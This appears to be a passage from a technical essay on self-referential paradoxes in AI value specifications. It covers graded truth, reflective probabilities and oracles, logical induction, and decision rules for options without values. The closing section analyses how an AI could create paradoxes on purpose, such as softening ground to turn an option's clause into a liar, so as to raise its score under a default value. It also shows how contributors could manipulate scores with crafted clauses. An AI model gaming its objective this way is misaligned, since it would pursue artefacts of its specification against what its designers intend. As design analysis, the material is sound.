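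Skow considers a person whose only desire is to be well off. Zero welfare is one solution, and whether there are others depends on how the desire's satisfaction varies with welfare. Suppose the desire has intensity 10, and its satisfaction rises in a straight line through zero and is complete at a welfare of 20. Then welfare W must equal 10 × W/20, and the only solution is 0. If satisfaction is complete at a welfare of 5 instead, the solutions are −10, 0 and 10. Skow thinks there may be no fact about how well off this person is. But he notes that anyone who ranks outcomes by the welfare in them needs a definite number, and an AI that maximises a score would need one too.

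### Field's reasons for giving up graded truth

Hartry Field called the graded theory "in some ways the most successful theory" he had considered up to that point in *Saving Truth from Paradox*. Smith (2010) explains in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field* that Field proved one can add a well-behaved truth predicate to a language without "every" and "some" without changing any other facts. Field gave up the theory because it does not extend to languages with these words. Greg Restall had shown in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* (1995) that the extended theory is ω-inconsistent. Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson later showed that some natural further assumptions about truth make it inconsistent outright.

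Restall's construction, which *Infinitesimally False* works through, becomes an endless series of options in a value specification:

- x₀ is good iff at least one option in the series is not good.
- Each later xₙ is good iff it is not the case that if xₙ₋₁ is good, then x₀ is not good.

In two-valued logic, the second clause would just mean "xₙ₋₁ and x₀ are both good". Under Łukasiewicz's rules, xₙ falls short of 1 by the sum of their shortfalls, capped at 1. If x₀ is 0.9, then x₁ is 0.8, x₂ is 0.7, and x₉ and all later options are 0.

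If x₀ is 1, every option in the series has value 1, so it is completely false that one of them is not good, and x₀ must be 0. If x₀ is even slightly less than 1, the shortfalls eventually add up to 1, so some option is not good at all, and x₀ must be 1. Therefore no value of x₀ is consistent. Each clause for a later option is continuous, but the clause for x₀ is discontinuous because it covers infinitely many options. QACI's language would allow clauses of this kind because it includes sums over universes.

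*Infinitesimally False* proposes to rescue the theory with values infinitely close to 1, and finds such a value for Restall's x₀. The paper leaves open whether this works in general. The result may be only a series of theories, each able to define truth for the smaller ones but not for itself, much like Tarski's levels.

Others doubt that the numbers mean anything. Łukasiewicz introduced his third value for statements about an open future, which are not yet true or false. Smith sees no sense in adding further values between this value and truth, and finds Field's explanation baffling. Skow doesn't believe in degrees of truth either. He thinks running a marathon in 3:01 may partly satisfy a desire to run it in three hours, even though it is completely false that the runner did so. Degrees of goodness may be easier to accept, since people often call one plan better than another, but this doesn't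 explain why a liar clause should make a plan half good.

### Davies's paradox of the number ten

One could also drop desires from the theory instead of changing how they count. The philosopher Dale Dorsey bases a person's welfare on what they judge to be good for them, provided that their judgements are coherent. The judgement that it is good for you to be badly off is incoherent, so it doesn't count and the original paradox disappears.

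Davies (2023) shows in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* that another paradox replaces that of the desire to be badly off. Exactly nine of Pythagoras's judgements about what is good for him have been satisfied, and his life is neutral overall. He also judges that he benefits if fewer than ten of his judgements of this kind, counting this one, are satisfied. If this judgement is satisfied, ten are satisfied, so it is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, only nine are, so it is satisfied. Subjectivism therefore cannot determine whether his life went well. The same problem arises for theories based on desires, preferences or goals.

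Dorsey's coherence requirement doesn't exclude Pythagoras's judgement, because it would cause no trouble if only eight others had been satisfied. If a food lover valued Julia Child's recipes but disvalued French cooking, the requirement would exclude one of those judgements, because the recipes are French and no change of circumstances could satisfy both. A stricter theory could ignore any value that a person cannot in fact fulfil together with their others. But then someone who wanted to be both a chef and an accountant, and could be only one, would lose nothing by giving up the other. Davies also considers requiring that judgements survive full consideration of the facts. Pythagoras's judgement might survive, since he could care about avoiding the number ten for its own sake even after giving up the superstition that started it.

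If the degree to which Pythagoras's judgement is satisfied fell smoothly from 1 at a total of nine to 0 at ten, Skow's method would satisfy it to degree ½ and bring his total to 9.5. But "fewer than ten" is a sharp threshold, so grading it this way changes what he values.

People who write value specifications have ordinary reasons to include such thresholds. A funding committee might decide that a reserve project is good iff fewer than ten projects are good. If exactly nine others are good, neither verdict on the reserve project is consistent with this clause. The committee can repair the clause by writing "fewer than ten *other* projects". But suppose two reserve projects have the repaired clause and exactly nine other projects are good. Then each reserve project is good iff the other is not, so the clauses don't determine which one to fund.

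## Probabilities and oracles that may randomise

Armstrong wrote that formal, Gödel-style conflicts among preferences "seem solvable" with some version of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that reasoning alone could settle. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π might assign a 10% probability to its being 7, and calculating it would change that probability to 0% or 100%.

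Probabilities do not help if the designers take the clauses as axioms and ask how likely each option is to be good. A probability distribution gives weight only to consistent possibilities, and no consistent possibility satisfies "Good(c) iff not Good(c)". The truth-teller clause is a law of logic, so Good(d) can have any probability. The Curry clause that a contributor wrote for option z still works as intended, because ordinary logic derives Good(z) from it, so every distribution that accepts the clause must give Good(z) probability 1.

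The constructions that handle self-reference mostly do so by changing what the clauses mention. A clause can refer only to the probability that an option is good, not to whether it is good. Probability then acts as a guard, much as provability did.

### A language that mentions its own probabilities

In 2013, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a language can contain a function for the probabilities of its own sentences, even though Tarski's theorem prevents it from containing its own truth predicate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their objections to Kripke's approach. In Kripke's languages, no predicate tests whether a sentence is undefined, and many sentences of interest, not only the paradoxes, are undefined.

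Write Pr(A) for the probability of A. A distribution is *coherent* if it comes from spreading a total weight of 1 over possible worlds in which the axioms hold, so that Pr(A) is the weight of the worlds where A is true. The symbol Pr also belongs to the language, and coherence alone lets it mean anything in those worlds. The *reflection principle* ties the symbol to the actual distribution. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

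if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

The distribution is thus certain of every correct statement that places one of its own probabilities strictly between two bounds.

By the diagonal lemma, the language has a sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(G) < ½". The principle leaves only one possible value for it:

1. Suppose Pr(G) is below ½. By reflection, the distribution is certain that Pr(G) is below ½. That is what G states, so Pr(G) = 1, a contradiction.
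2. Suppose Pr(G) is above ½. By reflection, the distribution is certain that Pr(G) is above ½. Then G is certainly false, so Pr(G) = 0, again a contradiction.
3. So Pr(G) = ½.

The third line would also lead to a contradiction if the principle covered closed intervals, which include their endpoints. We could then take a and b both to be ½. The distribution would assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) is exactly ½", which implies that G is false, so Pr(G) would be 0 instead of ½. With open intervals, the distribution need only assign probability 1 to Pr(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. It assigns probability ½ to "Pr(G) is below ½", as the equivalence with G requires.

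In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes the same effect with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The assigned probability is almost exactly 30%, with a 30% chance of being slightly under and a 70% chance of being slightly over. These differences are infinitely small in the possible worlds behind the distribution.

The reflection principle also implies a partial converse. If the distribution assigns positive probability to "Pr(A) lies between a and b, endpoints included", then Pr(A) does lie there. Otherwise, by reflection, the distribution would assign probability 1 to Pr(A) lying outside the interval, and the statement would have probability 0. The distribution can therefore be wrong about its own probabilities only by infinitely small amounts. One of the developers was content with this in the discussion under the post, since programmers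 don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

### Finding the distribution with Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem, which gave graded values to finite files, concerns functions that send each point to one point. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem allows a function f to send each point to a whole set of points, and says when some point belongs to its own set. An extension of it to infinitely many dimensions gives the distribution:

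1. The points are the coherent distributions that give the axioms probability 1. A mixture of two such distributions is another one, and so is a limit of a sequence of them.
2. For a distribution Q, let f(Q) contain every distribution that is certain of all the correct open-interval statements about Q. A member of f(Q) describes Q correctly but need not describe itself correctly.
3. f(Q) is never empty. Take any world in which the axioms hold, let the symbol Pr stand for Q there, and put all the weight on that world.
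4. If two distributions are certain of the same statements, so is any mixture of them. Mixtures of members of f(Q) therefore belong to f(Q) too.
5. Suppose Q₁, Q₂ and so on approach Q, that R₁, R₂ and so on approach R, and that each Rₙ belongs to f(Qₙ). Then R belongs to f(Q). If Q(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Qₙ(A) from some n on. Each later Rₙ is certain of this, and therefore so is R.
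6. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so some Q belongs to f(Q). It describes itself correctly, as reflection requires.

The proof needs open intervals at step 5. The sequence 0.6, 0.51, 0.501, … approaches ½, but none of its terms lies in the closed interval that contains only ½. So certainty about "exactly ½" could be required at the limit even though it is missing at every stage.

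Step 3 needs axioms that do not restrict the symbol Pr, as a commenter noticed. A value specification breaks this condition as soon as its clauses mention probabilities, but the step survives if Good occurs on the right-hand sides only inside Pr. In the chosen world, the facts and the numbers in Q then determine every right-hand side, and we can count each option as good or not good accordingly. Suppose we read each mention of "Good(x)" as "Pr(Good(x)) is at least ½". The test clauses then receive these probabilities:

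| Clause | Rewritten right-hand side | Probability of being good |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | p | 1 |
| (b) | Pr(Good(a)) ≥ ½ | 1 |
| (c) | Pr(Good(c)) < ½ | ½ |
| (d) | Pr(Good(d)) ≥ ½ | 0, ½ or 1 |
| (e) | if Pr(Good(e)) ≥ ½, then q | ½ |
| (f) | Pr(Good(a)) ≥ ½ or Pr(Good(c)) ≥ ½ | 1 |
| (g) | Pr(Good(c)) ≥ ½ or Pr(Good(c)) < ½ | 1 |

Option g does better here than it did with graded values, because every world obeys excluded middle regardless of c. If the probability of d is above ½, it must be 1, and if it is below ½, it must be 0, while ½ itself is stable. The contributor's Curry clause for z no longer works if the clause for z is a truth-teller, because z can then have probability 0, which gives e probability ½.

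*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to settle such truth-tellers with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. Clause (d) is a counterexample to a straightforward version. Every reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement "if Pr(Good(d)) is at least ½, then d is good", but some assign probability 0 to Good(d). When the guard was provability, the corresponding premise was enough to prove that d is good.

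### What the threshold decides

The ½ in the table comes from the threshold. If the liar clause instead reads "Good(c) iff Pr(Good(c)) < 0.3", the same argument gives c a probability of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.99 gives it 0.99. The original clause, "Good(c) iff not Good(c)", contains no number, so whoever rewrites it with probabilities determines the result by choosing the threshold.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a contributor writes the modest-looking sentence "option z is good iff it is less than certain that z is good". If Pr(Good(z)) were below 1, the distribution would assign probability 1 to that fact and hence to Good(z), which is a contradiction. So Pr(Good(z)) = 1. An AI that ranks options by their probability of being good would therefore rank z as high as the bridge that will carry the load, although no fact supports z.

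The distribution then gives "z is good" probability 1 and "the probability that z is good is 1" probability 0. Some mismatch of this kind is hard to avoid. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a small set of axioms and adds the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. A sentence like the contributor's makes the combination inconsistent.

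*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a reflective distribution must assign probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and obeys a reflection principle for all sentences at once. By comparison, Gödel's second theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency, but not that PA disproves it.

The principle also allows bad decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considers a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.1", which therefore has probability 0.1. Action A gives 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, while action B always gives 5. A appears to be worth 9, but there is a reflective distribution under which the agent certainly takes B. The agent evaluates A using the probability of G given that it takes A. Since it takes A with probability 0, reflection hardly constrains that conditional probability, and a value above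 ½ makes A look worse than B. This is the five-and-ten problem with a conditional probability in place of the spurious proof.

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for calculating the distribution. Christiano asked whether a formula could define a distribution that reflects on that same formula, and *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs one that a program can approximate. Because such a distribution is definable, it can't agree with every truth of arithmetic. As *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains, it would then yield a definition of arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

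### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, apply the same idea to programs. Their programs can toss coins and consult an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers a question in one step. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks, roughly, whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The program M may consult the same oracle. An oracle is *reflective* if it follows this rule for every program that is sure to halt with output 0 or 1:

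- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Let each clause be a program that returns 1 for "good" and 0 for "not good", and let it query the oracle with p = ½ wherever the clause mentions Good. The liar program queries the oracle about itself and returns the opposite of the answer, so if the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and the program would never return 1. If it were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r is ½ and the program returns 1 with probability ½. An oracle that always gave the same answer to the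 same query could not answer correctly about this program.

A program that asks 101 times and opposes the majority also gets ½. Asking more often gives a program a better estimate of r, but its output probability still varies continuously with r and so can't jump over the threshold. The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. At the threshold, the oracle may use any probability from 0 to 1, and this interval, unlike the set of two plain answers, contains all its mixtures.

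The oracle also gives a value to the QACI answer "1 if Score(a) is below 0.5, otherwise 0", if we treat Score as the output probability of a program that picks an answer at random according to the weights and evaluates it. If the other answers contribute 0.45 and this one has a weight of 0.1, Score is 0.45 + 0.1s, where s is the probability that the oracle reports a Score below 0.5. The only consistent solution is s = ½, which makes Score exactly 0.5. Skow's method gave the same numbers, but only after the designers had replaced the threshold with a slope.

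Armstrong's meta-preferences about weights can be treated similarly. Suppose a rule penalises every preference with a weight above ½, and one preference would have weight 0.8 without the penalty and 0.3 with it. If the rule is applied according to the final weight, neither value is consistent. An oracle can apply the penalty with probability 0.6, which gives an average weight of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. This gives some support to Armstrong's optimism, though someone who holds the preference may not accept that a lottery should determine how much it counts.

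The truth-teller program returns the oracle's answer about itself unchanged. It can return 1 always, never or half the time, and different reflective oracles can give it different probabilities. The other test clauses receive the probabilities in the earlier table, except that g's probability depends on how the programmer writes it. If the program queries the oracle about c once and stores the answer, "Good(c) or not Good(c)" is always true. If it queries the oracle separately for each half of the "or", the two answers are independent. The first half is then true with probability ½, the second is true in half of the remaining cases, and g is good with probability ¾.

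### Players who predict one another

Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracle for game theory. Standard game theory treats players as special objects, but a real player is a physical part of the world that other players reason about. In matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, and the second wants to differ from the first, so two deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly would lead to a contradiction.

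The construction turns a choice between two actions, 0 and 1, into a question about a probability. Let u(0) and u(1) be their utilities to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program E evaluates both actions in the agent's model of the world, which may contain other agents with access to the oracle, and returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

On average, the probability that E returns 1 is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and the other action if it is no. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise its answer, which makes the agent's choice random too.

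When several such agents meet, their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, which is Bruni's kind of equilibrium with random choices allowed. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each player shows heads with probability 1/2, whereas revision cycled through all four pairs of actions without settling. Ann and Ben's game, where both confessing and both staying silent are equilibria, has a third equilibrium in which each confesses with probability 1/6, so it has three solutions, like the truth-teller program.

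The connection also lets designers calculate answers for a finite file. For n questions and programs that each consult the oracle at most B times, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players, each with two actions. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives a set of answers that follows the rule. The seven test clauses, which each consult the oracle at most twice, need 35 players.

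### Approximating an oracle

The original rule does not cover programs that never halt. A stronger version makes the oracle answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. The oracle can arbitrarily assign any probability left over because M may run for ever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) call this redistributing the non-halting probability in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

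An oracle that may randomise can hide a gap in a value specification. Suppose the liar clause runs its own program instead of asking the oracle about it. The program never halts, so the oracle may treat it as good with any probability from 0 to 1. The AI then receives an ordinary-looking number, whereas Kripke's procedure would have left the option without a value.

In exchange, the oracle is far easier to approximate than Kripke's least fixed point. A function is *limit-computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, though there may be no way to compute how close each guess is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm uses finite approximations, the k-th of which covers the first k questions, with probabilities in multiples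 of 1/2ᵏ. To test an approximation, the algorithm runs each program for k steps and checks whether any answer already breaks the rule. It then searches for a chain of approximations that pass the test, each refining the one before.

Leike and colleagues also show that a reflective oracle cannot reliably tell which programs halt. Although it answers questions about what programs do, its random answers remove just enough information to prevent this. If a program could use every reflective oracle to decide halting, it could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program's own behaviour and do the opposite, and the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by randomising.

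Comparisons with Kripke's construction need some care because an oracle's clauses have to be programs. A clause about infinitely many options usually becomes a search that may never end. For example, the program for "review 0 is good iff at least one review is not good", from the series that caused ω-inconsistency, searches for a review that is not good. If the search never ends, the stronger rule lets the oracle decide.

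Wyeth and colleagues extend the results from two possible outputs to any finite number, so a clause's program could return one of several grades instead of only "good" or "not good". They mainly study the *grain of truth problem*. A player can learn to predict the other players by updating probabilities if the player's initial beliefs give the others' actual strategies positive probability. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class, because the other players are reasoning about this player too. The strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle form such a class.

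Leike and colleagues announced a solution in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues say that it did not formulate the original problem entirely correctly. That problem concerns players who know the game and always take the action that looks best. The version by Wyeth and colleagues covers these players and shows that they come close to a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. When the players do not know the game, the result requires Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. For designs where the definition of the AI's target includes people who try to predict the AI, both results guarantee that the predictions can be mutually consistent, but not that the people would want the resulting equilibrium.

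### Logical induction

Oracles and reflective distributions describe a finished state of belief, whereas *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that improves its probabilities day by day while a theorem prover slowly publishes results. This comes closest to what Armstrong had in mind. The reasoner's probabilities are treated as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of ½. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who follows a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this.

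For self-reference, they consider a series of sentences, one for each day:

Xₙ: the price of Xₙ on day n is below t.

Here t is a fixed number between 0 and 1. By their theorem on paradoxical sentences, the price of Xₙ on day n approaches t as n increases. If the price were at least 0.01 below t on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on those days, and a trader could buy it for less than t and later collect $1. If the price were at least 0.01 above t on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling it. Prices very close to t offer no such opportunity, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price and so cannot switch from a full buy just below t to a full sell just above it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues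 (2017) accordingly say that probabilistic beliefs avoid the paradoxes.

With t = ½, this gives the dated liar clause "option cₙ is good iff its price on day n is below ½". On day n the AI regards cₙ as about as likely to be good as not, but the clause has a definite answer. If the price is 0.4999, cₙ is good, and if it is 0.5001, cₙ is not good. The AI learns the answer once the theorem prover has checked the day's price. Its uncertainty was logical, and more reasoning removed it. But the answer depends on a tiny difference in the AI's own pricing and has nothing to do with whether anyone should want cₙ.

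The corresponding truth-teller is good iff its price on day n is at least ½. A price near 0 makes the sentence false and a price near 1 makes it true, so a trader can't profit much from either. The argument that fixed the liar's price therefore does not determine which price the truth-teller gets. If the clause is the plain "Good(d) iff Good(d)" and no other axiom mentions d, the axioms neither prove nor refute Good(d). By a further theorem, the price of such a sentence ends up strictly between 0 and 1. The exact price depends on the details of the algorithm.

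An author could also drop the date and write "Good(c) iff the price of Good(c) finally settles below ½". If the axioms are sound, they can neither prove nor refute Good(c), because a proof would drive the price to 1 and make Good(c) false, while a refutation would drive it to 0 and make Good(c) true. The price therefore settles between 0 and 1, but the theorem on dated sentences doesn't imply that it settles at ½.

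Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. They also point out that it does not make decisions, so designers would have to add a rule for acting on its prices.

### Intervals and frequencies

Two further approaches stay closer to Kripke and to revision theory. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's construction, starting from a collection of possible worlds with probabilities attached. At first, no sentence about probability has a truth value. "The probability of A is at least 0.6" becomes true once the worlds where A already counts as true have a total probability of at least 0.6, and false once the worlds where A counts as false have a total probability above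 0.4. As in Kripke's procedure, a sentence keeps its truth value once it has one, so the process reaches a least fixed point.

Both the liar and the truth-teller lack a value in every world, so the theory gives the probability of c only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. Other clauses have narrower bounds. Suppose the ground is firm with probability 0.7 and an option is good iff the ground is firm or c is good. The option is good in the firm worlds and has no value in the others, so the probability that it is good lies between 0.7 and 1. An interval is less convenient than a single number for an AI that has to act, but it shows that the remaining 0.3 comes from a clause that the facts do not settle.

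Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, instead obtain probabilities from revision sequences, by tracking how often a sentence is true over a sequence. The liar is true at every other stage, so its probability is ½. Here the clause keeps its original wording. At each step, c is good iff the right-hand side of its clause held one step earlier. A shift of one step makes no difference to a long-run frequency, so

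Pr(Good(c)) = Pr(not Good(c)) = 1 − Pr(Good(c)),

and the only solution is ½. The clause no longer holds as an equivalence, since its two sides have opposite truth values at every stage, but they have the same probability. The Curry clause (e) gets ½ in the same way when q is false, and g gets 1. The truth-teller has probability 0 or 1, depending on the starting guess. A designer could average over all starting guesses and give it ½ too, but the average would hide the difference between an option whose verdict keeps changing and one whose verdict depends on where the evaluator began.

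An AI with every fact and unlimited time to think would still give the liar c a probability of ½, so this ½ doesn't measure ignorance. Suppose another option, x, is good iff a vaccine works, and the present evidence also gives this a probability of ½. Testing the vaccine is worthwhile because the result will change the probability of x. No test will change the probability of c, so an AI that treats the two probabilities alike could waste resources investigating c.

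Frequencies can also give odd results in infinite files. If the endless series of reviews starts with nothing good, each review is good at all but a few of the finite stages, so the long-run frequency of its being good is 1. But at every finite stage some later review is not yet good, so "every review is good" has a frequency of 0. An AI that used these frequencies as probabilities would be certain that each review is good and also certain that not all of them are.

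## Choosing an action when some values are missing

When an evaluation rule gives an option no value, or a verdict that keeps changing, the designers still have to decide what the AI should do. Suppose an AI must either repair a bridge or choose option c, which has the liar clause. Grounded clauses give the repair a value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Option c would be worth 1 if it were good and 0 if it were not. The designers can complete the evaluation in several ways:

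| Completion | Treatment of c | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default of 0.5 | c counts as worth 0.5 | c |
| Worst value | c counts as worth 0, the lowest value on the scale | the repair |
| Interval with maximin | c may be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the AI compares the lower ends | the repair |
| Interval with an admissibility rule | same interval, but the AI rejects only options that are clearly worse | either |
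| Long-run frequency | c counts as worth ½, the share of revision stages at which it is good | c |
| Refusal | the AI stops or asks people | neither |

The clauses and the facts are the same in every row, so the completion alone determines whether the AI repairs the bridge.

### Defaults and the scale of values

With a fixed default d, the AI picks the option with the highest V(x), where

V(x) = the value of x if the evaluation rule gives it one, and d otherwise.

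A default of 0.5 ranks c above every grounded option worth less than 0.5, so it is not neutral even though it lies halfway up the scale.

Designers can also adopt a default without noticing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI predicts its observations with a mixture of programs. Some of these stop producing predictions, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. The formula for expected reward adds nothing for the shortfall, which amounts to giving death a reward of 0 from then on. They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are all negative. Subtracting the same number from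 every reward can therefore change the agent's choices, which would not happen with ordinary probabilities.

The same thing can happen with the bridge. On the original scale, a default of 0 makes the AI repair it. If the designers subtract 1 from every value but forget to change the default, the repair is worth −0.6 and c is still worth 0, so the AI chooses c. To avoid this, they can define the default as the lowest value on the scale. This follows *maximin*, a rule that ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, which Abraham Wald brought into statistics in the 1940s.

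### Keeping the whole interval

Designers can also keep every value that the evaluation rule leaves open instead of choosing a number. Decision theorists represent such ignorance by a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions consistent with the available information. For c, the set allows every probability of being good from 0 to 1. These distributions, like the fillings in supervaluation, don't have to satisfy the liar clause, since none could.

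Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for choosing with a credal set. Here P stands for any distribution in the set:

- *Γ-maximin*: choose the option whose lowest expected value over all P is highest.
- *Interval dominance*: reject x if the lowest expected value of some other option is above the highest expected value of x.
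- *Maximality*: reject x if some other option has a higher expected value than x under every P.
- *E-admissibility*: keep x only if at least one P makes it the best option, or equal best.

Troffaes cites Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler for Γ-maximin, Marco Zaffalon and colleagues for interval dominance, Peter Walley for maximality, and I. J. Good and Isaac Levi for E-admissibility. Γ-maximin selects the repair, because its lowest expected value is 0.4 and that of c is 0. The other three rules keep both options, since c is better if its probability of being good is above 0.4 and worse if it is below. Troffaes considers it an advantage that these three rules narrow the choice as information comes in, but no information will ever narrow the interval for c.

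E-admissibility and maximality differ more seriously when there is a third option. Suppose a launch has the liar clause, postponing is good iff the launch is not good, and further testing has a grounded value of 0.4. The launch and postponing are each worth 1 if good and 0 if not. If the launch is good with probability P, postponing is good with probability 1 − P, so one of them always has an expected value of at least 0.5. Testing is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps it, because the launch is no better than testing when P is 0.4 or less, and postponing is no better when P is 0.6 or more. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, maximality lets the distribution that favours an option vary from rival to rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single distribution that favours it over all of them. *Archimedean Choice Functions*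 (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms that characterise each rule.

Γ-maximin also selects testing in this case, but only if the AI cannot randomise. If it can, a fair coin toss between launching and postponing has an expected value of 0.5 whatever P is, and all four rules select the coin toss over testing, even though testing is the only option that any facts support. The plain worst-value rule avoids this because it gives both launching and postponing a value of 0, so the coin toss is also worth 0.

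The right way to handle a gap depends on whether it is an unknown fact or an absence of support. The coin toss would be a sensible hedge if either the launch or postponing were good and we didn't know which. Here the liar clause rules out any such unknown fact, so the worst-value rule is not too cautious.

### The Choquet integral

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies the interval approach to AIXI. It treats the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next rather than as a chance of death. Let ν(A) be the weight definitely committed to an event A. The weight committed to "A or B" can exceed the sum of the weights committed to A and to B. For the liar clause, we can set ν(good) = ν(not good) = 0 and ν(good or not good) = 1.

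To calculate an expected value from such weights, Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For values between 0 and 1, it is

V(x) = ∫₀¹ ν(the value of x is at least b) db.

V adds up, over all levels b, the weight committed to x being worth at least b. For the repair, the weight is 1 up to level 0.4 and 0 above it, so V is 0.4. For c, the weight is 0 at every level above 0, so V is 0. Suppose another option is worth 0.8 if the ground is firm, which has probability 0.7, and has a liar clause if the ground is soft. Its weight is 0.7 up to level 0.8 and 0 above it, so V is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

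The integral equals the lowest expected value over all distributions that give each event at least its committed weight, so it is a form of Γ-maximin. It also shifts with the scale, which avoids the problem with a fixed 0. But the result depends on the worst outcome the designers include. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward, with each step counting half as much as the one before. Action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. If the missing future counts as 0, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing 1 is worth 1. Under the Choquet integral, the missing future counts as an endless series of 1s, because no lower reward exists. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the pessimistic agent chooses 2 despite the risk of ending the interaction.

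The Choquet value has a practical advantage because, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate it from below. The worst-value rule has a similar advantage with Kripke's least fixed point, where an AI often cannot tell a gap from a verdict it has not found yet. If the AI counts both as the lowest value, further search can raise an option's value but never lower it. Wyeth and Hutter caution that treating missing weight as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the remaining weight instead.

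### Frequencies and refusals

The long-run frequency of an option is the limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n revision stages at which it is good. This is a reasonable score for an AI that acts at a random stage, but contributors can manipulate it. Suppose the verdicts on five options count in binary, as in the earlier example of a long revision cycle, and z is good iff at least one of the five is not good. All five are good together at only one stage in 32, so z has a frequency of 31/32 from any starting point. No fact supports z, yet it scores higher than almost every option whose grounded value is less than perfect.

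Under refusal, the AI acts only if every option it compares has a value, and otherwise stops or asks people. C. K. Chow gave character-reading machines a similar "reject" option in 1957, for cases where a likely error would be worse than a refusal. In a value specification, refusal lets any contributor block every decision with a single liar clause. A narrower version sets aside only the options without values and chooses among the rest, so the AI repairs the bridge. If the AI does ask people, they cannot work out a value for c from the liar clause and can only replace the clause.

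### When the AI can create a gap

Troffaes assumes that the uncertain facts do not depend on the decision. This assumption fails if the AI can affect whether a clause is paradoxical. For instance, the audit of team B and the option of adopting team A's proposals formed a liar loop only when the ground was soft, and an AI with a fire hose could soften it.

Suppose option x has the grounded value v on firm ground and a gap on soft ground, which the AI fills with the default d. The best alternative is worth m. If the AI leaves the ground alone, it can get the higher of v and m. If it softens the ground, it can get the higher of d and m. The AI therefore prefers to soften the ground whenever d is above both v and m. With v = 0.4, m = 0.3 and d = 0.5, it would give up as much as 0.1 to create the paradox, although this improves nothing.

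Even a default d below v can reward the AI for creating paradoxes selectively. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if a levee holds and 0 if it fails, each with probability ½, so its expected value is 0.5. If the AI can make the plan's clause paradoxical only when the levee fails, the expected value becomes 0.5 + 0.5d, which is higher for any d above 0. Only a default at the bottom of the scale ensures that a gap never raises an option's value.

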